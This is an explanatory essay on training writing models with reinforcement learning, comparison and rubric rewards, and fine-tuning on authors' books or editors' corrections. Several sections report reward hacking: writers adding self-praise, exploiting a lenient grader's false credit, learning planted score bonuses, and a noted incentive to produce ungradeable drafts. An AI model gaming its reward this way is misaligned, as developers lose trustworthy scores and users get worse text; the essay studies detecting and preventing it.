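| 1 | 2.0 | +1.39 | 25% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 1.2 | +0.28 | 25% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.28 | 25% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 0.0 | −1.39 | 25% | 21.6% |

The last two columns assume that the writer can produce only these four drafts and is at first equally likely to write each one. The training step multiplies each probability by exp(0.1 × advantage), then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The changes are small because training repeats the step on thousands of prompts.

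A real writer model generates one word or part of a word at a time, so training makes a draft more likely by making each of its words more likely in its position. Training reinforces every word in draft 1 equally, including the words of any clumsy sentence. Clumsy sentences become less likely only if similar ones keep appearing in drafts that score badly.

The writer learns only from differences in score between drafts in the same group, so it learns nothing when they all score the same. A judge that adds five points to every draft changes nothing. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, consider a judge that only passes or fails each attempt. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of passing, all eight attempts in a group will fail 43 per cent of the time. The model judge that gave every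 AI story five out of five for creativity would be useless as a reward for the same reason.

### Holding the writer back

Training usually includes two brakes. One limits the size of each update: once a word's probability has changed by about a fifth, the update stops pushing it further. The other is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In its simplest form, training maximises the score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the writer's drafts have moved from their original values. The best compromise gives each draft a probability proportional to

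starting probability × exp(score / β)

With β at 1, the four drafts end up with probabilities of 53, 24, 16 and 7 per cent, but with β at 0.1, the writer produces draft 1 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A small β therefore constrains the writer only weakly. Some developers leave the penalty out, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*.

The penalty helps because the judge is most reliable on drafts like the ones it was trained on, which often resemble the writer's early work. But it limits only how far the writer moves, so it penalizes a small change for the worse no more than an equally small change for the better.

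### Rewards from comparisons

An ordinary reward model has to place every story on a single scale. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead used comparisons between texts to train a 32-billion-parameter model at Alibaba, mostly on Chinese writing. Their judge, a generative reward model, reads a request and two texts, writes down the principles that matter for that request, critiques both texts and scores each from 0 to 10.

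The researchers first asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to critique 1,000 pairs of texts that people had already compared. They kept the 500 pairs for which Claude chose the same text as people did, regardless of which text came first, and trained the critic to imitate those critiques. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the critic when its verdicts matched people's.

The researchers had the writer produce 16 drafts for each prompt and chose one at random as a reference. The critic compared the drafts with the reference. A draft that beat it got +1 and any other got −1, and these numbers replaced the advantages in the calculation above. If draft 2 had been the reference in the lighthouse example, draft 1 would have got +1 and drafts 3 and 4 would have got −1, although draft 3 was much better than draft 4. If 13 or more of the 16 drafts got the same result, the researchers skipped the prompt,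 because the reference was probably unusually good or bad. The reference comes from the current batch, so it improves along with the writer.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test | Average length | Length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Trained on an ordinary reward model's scores | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero, trained on comparisons | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

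Anyone who relied only on WritingBench, a public test that a model grades, would have chosen the wrong writer. The writer trained on ordinary scores did best on it, although some of its outputs had turned into gibberish. On average, more than a fifth of each output was text explaining how well it had met the request.

The in-house test is more believable, but its scores come from another reward model, which Jia and colleagues trained on people's judgements of answers to the same 211 requests. People did compare texts by a related model, Writing-R1, which was trained on examples before the same reinforcement learning. On 166 requests, they preferred it to its earlier version 47 times, preferred the earlier version 13 times and saw no difference 106 times. Against a version trained on ordinary scores, it won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times. Two equally good models would produce a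 split at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time. These human judgements are good evidence that training helped, but weak evidence that comparisons work better than scores.

The critic matched people's choices on 57.5 per cent of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7 per cent for the ordinary reward model, yet the writer trained with the critic did better on the in-house test. Raychev and colleagues also found that the most accurate judge often wasn't the best one to train with. But the writer trained with the ordinary reward model used standard GRPO, so the update rule may explain some of the difference between the two writers' results.

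*Rewarding Creativity*, published in January 2026 by another group at Alibaba, includes a cleaner comparison. Professional screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs but didn't record their reasons. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge pairs and give reasons, and kept about 1,400 examples in which it agreed with the screenwriter whichever story was shown first. They trained the reward model on those examples, then trained it further on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several leading models had agreed on a winner.

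On 500 new pairs, the reward model agreed with screenwriters 68.3 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 62.0 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0 and an ordinary reward model 54.1. The researchers then trained a 72-billion-parameter writer with the random-reference method from *Writing-Zero*. People compared its stories with other models' on 300 prompts:

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
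|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A version trained by standard GRPO on an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

When the researchers changed only the reward model, the writer trained with the new one won 62.7 per cent of comparisons against the writer trained with the ordinary one. This is better evidence for using a judge that reasons than *Writing-Zero* provides, although the ordinary reward model was barely better than chance and so was easy to beat. The paper identifies the judges of the 500 test pairs as screenwriters but calls the people who compared the finished stories only "annotators". The format may also have helped the writer beat Gemini because, unlike Gemini, it had been trained on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each with a background, an outline and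 character profiles.

### Rewards from a rubric

With a rubric, a model grader decides whether a draft meets each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a reward. A typical formula adds the points earned for good qualities to the points for faults avoided, then divides by the total available. The rubric for the bakery memos has ten points for good qualities and a two-point deduction for a factual error. Memo A earned eight points and avoided the error, so its reward is 10/12, or 0.83. Memo B earned all ten but made the error, so its reward is also 10/12. If both memos were in the same group, their rewards would not teach the writer to prefer one over the other.

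A plain sum also lets a draft make up for a serious failure with minor virtues. A memo that told the baker she had lost her lease could still earn points for citing clause 14 and recommending a next step. In training on image tasks, Yu and colleagues prevent this by marking some criteria as essential. A response gets a reward of zero if it fails any essential criterion or gets stuck repeating itself. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for legal work, normally treating the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes as foundations and extra nuance as a bonus. *LexReward* (2026) turns a general classification of what makes legal answers good into rubrics for training a reward model.

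Small choices in the code also affect what the writer learns. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains on open-ended writing, a draft gets a reward of 0.4 if the grader's scoring fails. If genuine attempts at a difficult prompt usually got 0.3, the writer could get a higher reward by producing drafts the grader couldn't score. Dropping those drafts from the batch would remove that incentive.

Physicians wrote separate grading criteria for each conversation in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on these criteria, with another model as the grader. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4, while its WritingBench score fell from 4.5 to 4.1. The model learned to meet more of the physicians' criteria, which doesn't necessarily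 mean it gave better advice.

Experts can also contribute without writing a rubric for every task. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. They condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked a model grader's scores against expert grades they had held back before they began training. The trained model found the right documents up to 6 per cent more often than models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. The researchers could measure this directly because they knew which documents contained the answers, a check that isn't available for a market-entry memo.

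### How score and quality come apart

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 stories by an untrained writer are ordinary, 99 are good, and one ends with a paragraph about how well it has fulfilled the request. The reward model gives these three kinds 0, 1 and 2 points. Editors would give them 0, 1 and −1. The formula for the best compromise between score and penalty then shows what happens as the developer loosens the penalty:

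| 1/β | Self-praising stories | Average reward score | Average editors' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 12.3% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 79.9% | 1.79 | −0.60 |

At first the writer mostly learns to produce good stories, because it already writes 99 of them for every self-praising one. As training goes on, self-praising stories become dominant because they score higher. The reward score rises throughout, so it can't show the developer when to stop. Before training, the reward model was wrong about only one story in a thousand, so a test on a few hundred stories would probably have missed the problem.

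In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern, which researchers call over-optimisation. They found that true reward rises, peaks and then falls as a model trains against a learned reward model, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rubric Dropout*. Experiments published in 2026 show that writers can exploit rubrics too, even though rubrics replace one opaque score with criteria that people can read.

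### A lenient grader and three strict ones

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model at Scale AI to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a software-generated rubric. During training, the grader was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

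Before training, the cheaper grader agreed with the majority of the three reference judges on 83 per cent of medical criteria, and the other grader on 92 per cent, so the cheaper one looked usable. But when the model was trained with the cheaper grader, its score from that grader rose sharply while its score from the reference judges soon levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly satisfied according to the training grader were rejected by all three reference judges.

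| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | from 39% to 65% | from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weaker grader, roughly two-thirds of the new credit it gave for medical answers was therefore undeserved. Writer models two and four times as large did no better. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the better grader was still improving when training ended.

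The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds, which the bakery memo can illustrate. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, as when a memo mentions the ten-day period but not that the baker paid within it. In 35 per cent, the grader inferred something that wasn't in the answer. For example, a memo might call the notice invalid without giving a reason, and the grader would credit it with explaining the rule about registered post. In the remaining 29 per cent, the answer was on the right subject but didn't make the required point, as when a memo discusses notice periods in general but the criterion is about clause 22.

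The cheap grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the better one, with nearly the same mix of kinds. Splitting "applies the ten-day period and shows that the client paid in time" into two criteria should prevent many mistakes of the first kind. Asking the grader to quote the sentence that earns the credit should help with the second.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is wrong

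A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

The judges without the rubric also scored individual qualities on a seven-point scale. The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but lower on factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including things, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 per cent was for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share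 of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its answers also became much longer and contained more false claims.

Experts' rubrics have a similar imbalance, since 76 per cent of the weight in HealthBench is for including things. This casts some doubt on the small model's gain from 42.8 to 47.4, which Wang and colleagues measured with HealthBench's own criteria. A lawyer's rubric for a brief would probably be imbalanced too, because it's easy to list six precedents that a good brief should discuss but impossible to list every way of being tedious or misleading about them.

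The evidence is limited because all the judges were models and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of subject and grader. Asking the judges about conciseness may also have made them harder on long answers. But model judges usually favour longer text, so their preference for the shorter answers is stronger evidence. The result is a good reason to include one question about overall quality, without a rubric, in any evaluation of a model trained on rubrics.

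### Planting a bias to see when training finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows which mistakes the judge makes or when the writer begins to exploit them. Wang and colleagues solved this by planting known mistakes. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. They tested each feature on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, and tracked the reward with and without the bonus.

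The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, this took 68 steps for blessings, 91 for the favoured words and 460 for self-praise. On the other tasks, it took 116 for the words, 301 for the layout and 478 for self-praise. The model was quicker to exploit features that already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training was making them more common anyway. Self-praise was at first associated with worse answers, so the model was slow to find it, but exploiting it eventually brought the HealthBench score down to 36.1, well below the 42.8 from before training.

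A short trial run can therefore look fine even if the judge has a serious weakness. The researchers suspect that nothing happened in two of the runs, on blessings and layout, because the model rarely produced the feature and needed more time to discover it.

The researchers also built an AI agent that reads training logs and looks for the point where exploitation begins. It sees the prompts, answers and total scores but not the planted bonus, and it compares early answers with late ones. Its best version found all six cases, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that read each step separately missed three of the six, because self-praise in one answer looks harmless unless the reader can see that every answer contains it. These results are probably a best case, because several natural biases operate together, which makes them harder to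 find than planted ones.

### Dropping criteria at random

If every training step uses the same criteria, a trick that satisfies one of them is rewarded every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing a random part of the rubric at each step. They still graded all the drafts for a prompt on the same criteria, because otherwise a draft could score higher just by being graded on easier ones.

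They trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to questions from other collections. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest models, at eight billion parameters.

| Criteria removed | Medical, best score | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
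|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With the full rubric, the medical score peaked at about step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The science score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, all the science answers reached the maximum length, with repeated headings and placeholder lists. Removing half the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. Removing 60 per cent of them gave slightly worse medical results than removing none.

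Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If two criteria both reward a clear structure and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both will be absent only a quarter of the time. The researchers improved the results further by removing similar criteria together.

Dropping criteria is worth trying because it takes one line of code and no extra grading, but stopping training in time matters much more. The science model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late-training average of the model trained with half the criteria removed.

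### Noticing trouble in time

To combine these findings, a publisher training a model to write short stories can save a copy of the original model before training and set aside 200 prompts to keep out of training. At every check, the current version of the model writes a story for each of these prompts.

A second judge, from a different developer than the training judge, then compares these stories with the original model's. It judges each pair in both orders. It has no rubric, so it can detect faults that no criterion mentions. Its verdicts are always kept out of the reward because the writer would learn to exploit them too. A check every 20 steps is affordable even with an expensive judge.

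For writers that train on rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues propose another signal that needs no judge. They show the writer the rubric, let it answer, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answer without seeing the rubric. That probability rises as the writer learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score. The signal can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the writer has learned to follow the rubric it was given.

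The publisher should also use a program to track the average length of the stories, how often the same five-word phrase appears in different stories, how many stories end on the same image, and how many describe their own merits. If a phrase has gone from 1 per cent of stories to 20 per cent, someone can delete it from fifty of them and have the training judge score both versions. If the scores drop without the phrase, the judge is rewarding it.

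Both judges may like the same bad habits, so experts have to read some of the stories as well. In *Writing-Zero* and *Rewarding Creativity*, people compared the models after training had finished, when it was too late to change course. The publisher could instead ask editors to make 100 blind comparisons at each of three points during training, between the current version and the last one they approved. At ten minutes a story, this would take about 100 hours. If the two versions were equally good, the current one would win fewer than 40 or more than 60 of the 100 comparisons only about 4 per cent of the time. Each editor should also read twenty stories by the current version in a row, because repetition is hard to see in single pairs.

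The publisher has to write down its stopping rule before training starts, because a rising training score makes it tempting to continue. It could stop when the second judge's score hasn't reached a new high for three checks in a row, or when the editors prefer the earlier version in more than 60 of 100 comparisons. It then goes back to the version with the second judge's highest score and asks the editors to confirm the choice.

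That final comparison needs new prompts. If the second judge assessed ten equally good versions, each on a separate set of 100 pairs, luck alone would make the best-looking one appear nearly eight points better than it was. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small model was trained on prompts with expert-curated criteria and checked ten times on 81 other prompts, and the version with the highest score was chosen. The reported gain, from 0.756 to 0.795, was measured on those same 81 prompts, so some of it may be luck.

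If the editors confirm that quality has peaked, more training against the same reward model won't help. The publisher can have the editors compare several hundred of the writer's latest stories, including some that show its newest habits, and retrain the reward model on their choices. The reward model will then have been trained on examples of editors rejecting those habits, and the writer's training can resume from the last version the editors approved.

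## Learning from experts' own writing and edits

So far the experts have only judged texts that someone else wrote. A publisher could instead pay a novelist to write the library story, or have an editor correct the model's version, and train the model on the result.

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to use finished work. It goes through the novelist's story word by word and adjusts the model to make each word she used more likely at that point. If she wrote "she put the book on the counter and waited" and the model had given "sighed" a higher probability than "waited", training makes "waited" more likely there. A 450-word story gives 450 such corrections, while a reward gives one number for the whole text. Nobody has to explain what makes the story good, but the model learns to imitate the novelist's weak sentences as well as her best ones.

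### Training a model on one novelist's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well this works for literary prose. They took one passage from each of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Annie Ernaux, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. People and language models then wrote their own version of each passage from a detailed summary of what happens in it, using the author's style and up to 450 words. In the passage by Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, the narrator records the news on 11 September 2001 and keeps rewatching a woman jump from one of the towers.

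The human writers were 28 people from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They received the summary, 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. They had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. For each author, three of the writers each wrote an excerpt.

In the first part of the experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions as the people. In the second part, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. The copy then learned to turn the descriptions back into the author's passages. The researchers left the test passage out of the training data.

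The 28 writers also served as readers, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific. Readers saw a human excerpt and a machine excerpt without labels and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. They had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or had AI write their reasons. The study collected 10,920 judgements.

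### Reading the odds ratios

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of something happening are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the machine's excerpt 74 per cent of the time, the odds of choosing it are 74 to 26, or 2.85. The odds of choosing the human excerpt are 26 to 74, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8.1. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human text.

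These odds ratios make preferences look larger than they are. One excerpt wins whenever the other loses, so each ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the machine's text almost three times as often as the human text. The paper describes ratios of 0.13 and 0.16 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but they mean that readers chose it between two and a half and three times as often. The percentages below are calculated from the odds ratios.

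| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Chose the machine | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the MFA readers' preferences, much more strongly for style than for quality. They preferred the machine excerpts for quality 58 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 63. The interval allows for differences between readers, but all 270 of these judgements concerned the same 30 machine excerpts, one for each author. When general readers are included, readers preferred the machine excerpt in more than half of the quality judgements for 28 of the 30 authors. General readers made 21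 of every 24 of those judgements, so this is limited evidence about trained readers.

Fine-tuning seems to have removed the chatbot habits that trained readers dislike. The AI detector Pangram classified 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. MFA readers were less likely to choose prompted excerpts that the detector scored as more machine-like, and clichés accounted for part of that effect. After fine-tuning, the effect largely disappeared. This can't be the whole explanation, because general readers had never minded the chatbot style and their preference for the machine's text also grew. Some of the change could come from differences between the two sets of excerpts, since the prompted ones covered 20 more authors and came from three models.

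### What the reversal shows

The result shows that a chatbot's usual prose is a poor guide to what the underlying model can write. Putting twenty sample passages in a prompt didn't change GPT-4o's usual style, but training it on books did. The 30 authors included Tony Tulathimutte, who had written two books, and Haruki Murakami, who had written 22, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relation between the amount of text and the model's win rate.

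But the novelist had already chosen the scene, characters, point of view and order of events, and the summary supplied them, so the writers and models only had to write the sentences. In the library story, they would be told that the woman returns the book, what the librarian says and where the story stops. An editor would probably care more about those decisions than about the sentences.

The MFA writers also had some disadvantages. They were writing in someone else's voice, which may not produce their best work, and they had only 20 sample passages, while the model had the author's complete works. The researchers generated new outputs when the model left out part of the summary or copied the original. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned model's excerpts. If nobody edited the human excerpts in the same way, that was a further disadvantage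 for the writers.

The experiment also did not compare the quality of the machine's excerpts with that of the novelists' own passages. It therefore shows that a machine's imitation of Margaret Atwood can beat a graduate student's, but not that the machine can write as well as she does.

Writing a good new book is harder still. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that models at the time couldn't keep plot and themes coherent over thousands of words. They argue that a person can steer a model through a book one excerpt at a time, and that models will eventually write coherently at that length without help. That is plausible for a book in a familiar style. But novelists often change their style from one book to the next, and training on the earlier books pushes the model to repeat the old one. The experiment also didn't test whether a model could find a subject worth writing a new book about.

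### Copyright and consent

Buying an author's e-books doesn't give a developer permission to train on them. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and courts consider, among other things, how the copying affects the market for the original work. Chakrabarty and colleagues, one of whom is a professor at Columbia Law School, argue that their results are evidence of such an effect. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81. They calculate that an MFA writer would earn $25,000 for a manuscript of that length at the experiment's rates. The $81 doesn't include the human work of turning raw output into a publishable book.

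They conclude that training a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use, although copyright doesn't protect style itself. They think general-purpose training has a stronger claim to fair use. The courts haven't settled the matter. When 13 authors sued Meta, the judge accepted that a flood of machine-written books could harm the market for human-written ones, but ruled for Meta.

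The experiment measured which text people prefer when they don't know who wrote it, and that may differ from what they buy. The researchers acknowledge that knowing who wrote the text might change readers' choices, and that a low price might change them back. A magazine that wants a model to write in its house style can avoid the legal question by paying its contributors for a licence.

### Corrections as training data

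An editor's corrections show which phrases were weak and what she would put in their place. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) proposed using such edits to bring AI writing closer to what people want. Its dataset, LAMP, contains 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, along with versions edited by expert writers, who made an average of eight edits per paragraph. Both the original and the edited version of each paragraph have a quality score from 1 to 10.

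Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on this collection. They point out that when people must choose between two drafts, both may be bad. An edited paragraph is at least better than the draft in the editor's opinion. It also describes the same events, so no one has to search for a closely matched pair.

Their best reward model was a small one trained on 1,000 of the paragraphs, both to choose the better of two versions and to predict the scores. The researchers tested it on 4,729 pairs from five collections, alongside the AI detector Pangram and OpenAI's o3 prompted to act as a judge.

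| Pairs | Trained on edits | AI detector | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror, human against AI | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Art or Artifice, stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| LAMP, new paragraphs | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Style Mimic, human against human | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| LM Arena, AI against AI, crowd votes | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

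The detector, built only to recognise machine text, did slightly better on average than o3, so a high average on this test can come partly from telling human writing from machine writing. Without Synthetic Mirror, the average for WQRM, the edit-trained model, falls to 68 per cent. WQRM did no better than o3 when both texts were by people, one an award-winning author and the other an MFA student imitating that author. It also failed on the *StoryAlign* test.

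To see whether the scores could improve a model's writing, the researchers trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on the recorded edits. The models learned to list the weak phrases in a draft, write replacements and insert them. For each of 100 drafts, a model produced 20 edited versions and the reward model scored them. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, the top-scoring version and a randomly chosen version that had also outscored the draft, without knowing which was which. The average ranks were 2.26 for the first draft, 2.09 for the random version and 1.58 for the top-scoring one, so most of the improvement came from picking the best of many attempts.

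The writers agreed with the reward model 66 per cent of the time. Agreement rose from 55 per cent when two scores were within half a point of each other to 80 per cent when they were more than three points apart. A developer using such a model should therefore ignore small differences in score. Choosing one version out of 20 also optimizes against the reward model much less than reinforcement learning does, so the experiment doesn't show that these scores would be safe to train against for thousands of steps.

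### The limits of a repaired draft

A reward model trained on AI paragraphs and their corrected versions has no examples of excellent human prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to extend its range by adding 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each labelled 10, and 80 by MFA students in literary magazines, each labelled 7.5. After retraining, the model gave 50 passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Language models writing from a 30-word prompt received median scores between 4.8 and 6.6. When the prompt described the content in detail, the newest models of early 2025 reached about 7.0 and MFA students reached 8.6.

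The researchers conclude that language models are far behind trained writers. This may have been true, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The labels of 10 and 7.5 added for 180 paragraphs reflected the writers' reputations, not anyone's judgment of the paragraphs themselves. A reward model trained on such labels will tend to give high scores to anything that resembles prize-winning prose.

The improvement with detailed prompts is more informative because the same reward model scored the same language models both times. It suggests that a good plan improves a model's writing. This is another reason to be cautious about the fine-tuning experiment, in which every excerpt started from a novelist's plan.

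### Building a judge from published work

Expert writing can also teach a judge what to reward. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes RL-XAR, or reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. The researchers, from Meta and three universities, developed the method because ordinary model judges undervalue expert prose. They removed a section from well-written scientific papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement. When the two models judged the sections, they preferred the model-written version to the original in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With an ordinary rubric, they preferred the model-written version every time. Training a model on these judgments would therefore teach it to write less like the experts.

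RL-XAR changes the rubric until the experts win, then trains on it:

1. The writer model receives the text around a missing expert passage and writes its own version at about the same length.
2. Another model reads the surrounding text and writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria. A judge uses it to score both versions.
3. An optimiser model sees the scores and the judge's reasons, then rewrites the instructions for making rubrics so that the experts' lead grows. After several rounds, the researchers keep the instructions that work best on passages they had held back.
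4. The writer trains by reinforcement learning on the new rubrics. The researchers then look for rubrics on which the experts still lead and train again, until they can't find any.

The optimiser needed only 13 scientific papers. On the held-back papers, the human sections scored 4.2 points below the machine's under the first rubrics and 2.8 points above under the later ones, on a ten-point scale. The first rubrics listed facts that a section should mention, so the machine gained points by summarising the whole paper in every section. The later ones gave credit for leaving out material that belonged elsewhere.

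The researchers used the method to train Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model. GPT-5.6 assigned the scores below using the learned rubrics, and they are scaled so that the human text gets 10. For papers, each score is the writer's lowest across three successive sets of rubrics.

| Writer | Paper sections | Story continuations | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
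| Qwen3.5-27B after RL-XAR | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Best other model | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

In blind comparisons with the untrained model, Li and colleagues preferred the trained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. These margins are too large to be luck. But the researchers were judging their own method, knew which faults it was meant to remove, and aren't experts in fiction. They also didn't run blind comparisons of the trained model with Claude or the original authors. Their judgments therefore support a large improvement over a weak starting point, but the claim that the trained model has overtaken the leading models depends on the method's own rubrics.

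### Good writing or human writing?

RL-XAR rewards whatever separates expert passages from the machine's, including differences unrelated to quality. The stories came from out-of-copyright novels, and the ones used to build and test the rubrics were by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. Because those novels are old, a rubric could favour them for sounding old-fashioned as well as for being good. The optimiser's instructions tell it to look for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but an instruction is a weak safeguard. The first *StoryAlign* reward model probably learned superficial tells of this kind.

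The trained story writer showed signs of the problem. Its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors, and it went from using far fewer semicolons than they did to using 50% more, while its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. When Li and colleagues added a program that rewarded staying close to the human figures, the average sentence fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. This fixes the drift by explicitly rewarding resemblance to human text, but a story can match the authors' average sentence length and still be dull.

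Some of the learned criteria also turn a common habit into a rule. One set of instructions allows an abstract to mention broad gains but no methods or exact results. Many good abstracts include methods and exact results, including the one for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, which lists all eight odds ratios.

After the first round of training on papers, the writing model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on. On a second set of rubrics, its score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0. This looks like reward hacking, and a second round of training fixed it. But eight of the ten models in the comparison also scored higher than the human authors on that second set, so the rubrics aren't a reliable way to identify expert writing either.

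The best evidence that the rubrics measure more than human authorship comes from comparing papers of different quality. The human sections scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's versions in well-written papers, 0.95 higher in average ones and 0.37 higher in poorly written ones. People wrote all of these papers, so a rubric that only detected human authorship should have given similar leads. The evidence would be stronger if experts had sorted the papers by quality. Li and colleagues used a language model's ratings to choose the "expert" papers for their rubrics, and apparently to sort these papers too.

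A more direct test would use pairs in which the human text is worse, such as a beginner's clumsy story and a machine story that several editors liked. If the beginner's story scores higher on the rubrics, they are measuring authorship. The LAMP paragraphs would be another test, because both versions in each pair started as machine text.

### What an hour of an expert's time buys

In the fine-tuning experiment, MFA readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, the same as for writing one 450-word excerpt. If pay roughly reflects time, an expert can judge ten pairs in the time it takes to write one excerpt. Existing work is far cheaper because someone has already paid for the writing. Edits can be nearly free when experts make them as part of their job. For example, a law firm partner produces training data whenever they mark up a junior lawyer's summary-judgment brief, though the firm would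 need its clients' consent to use confidential drafts.

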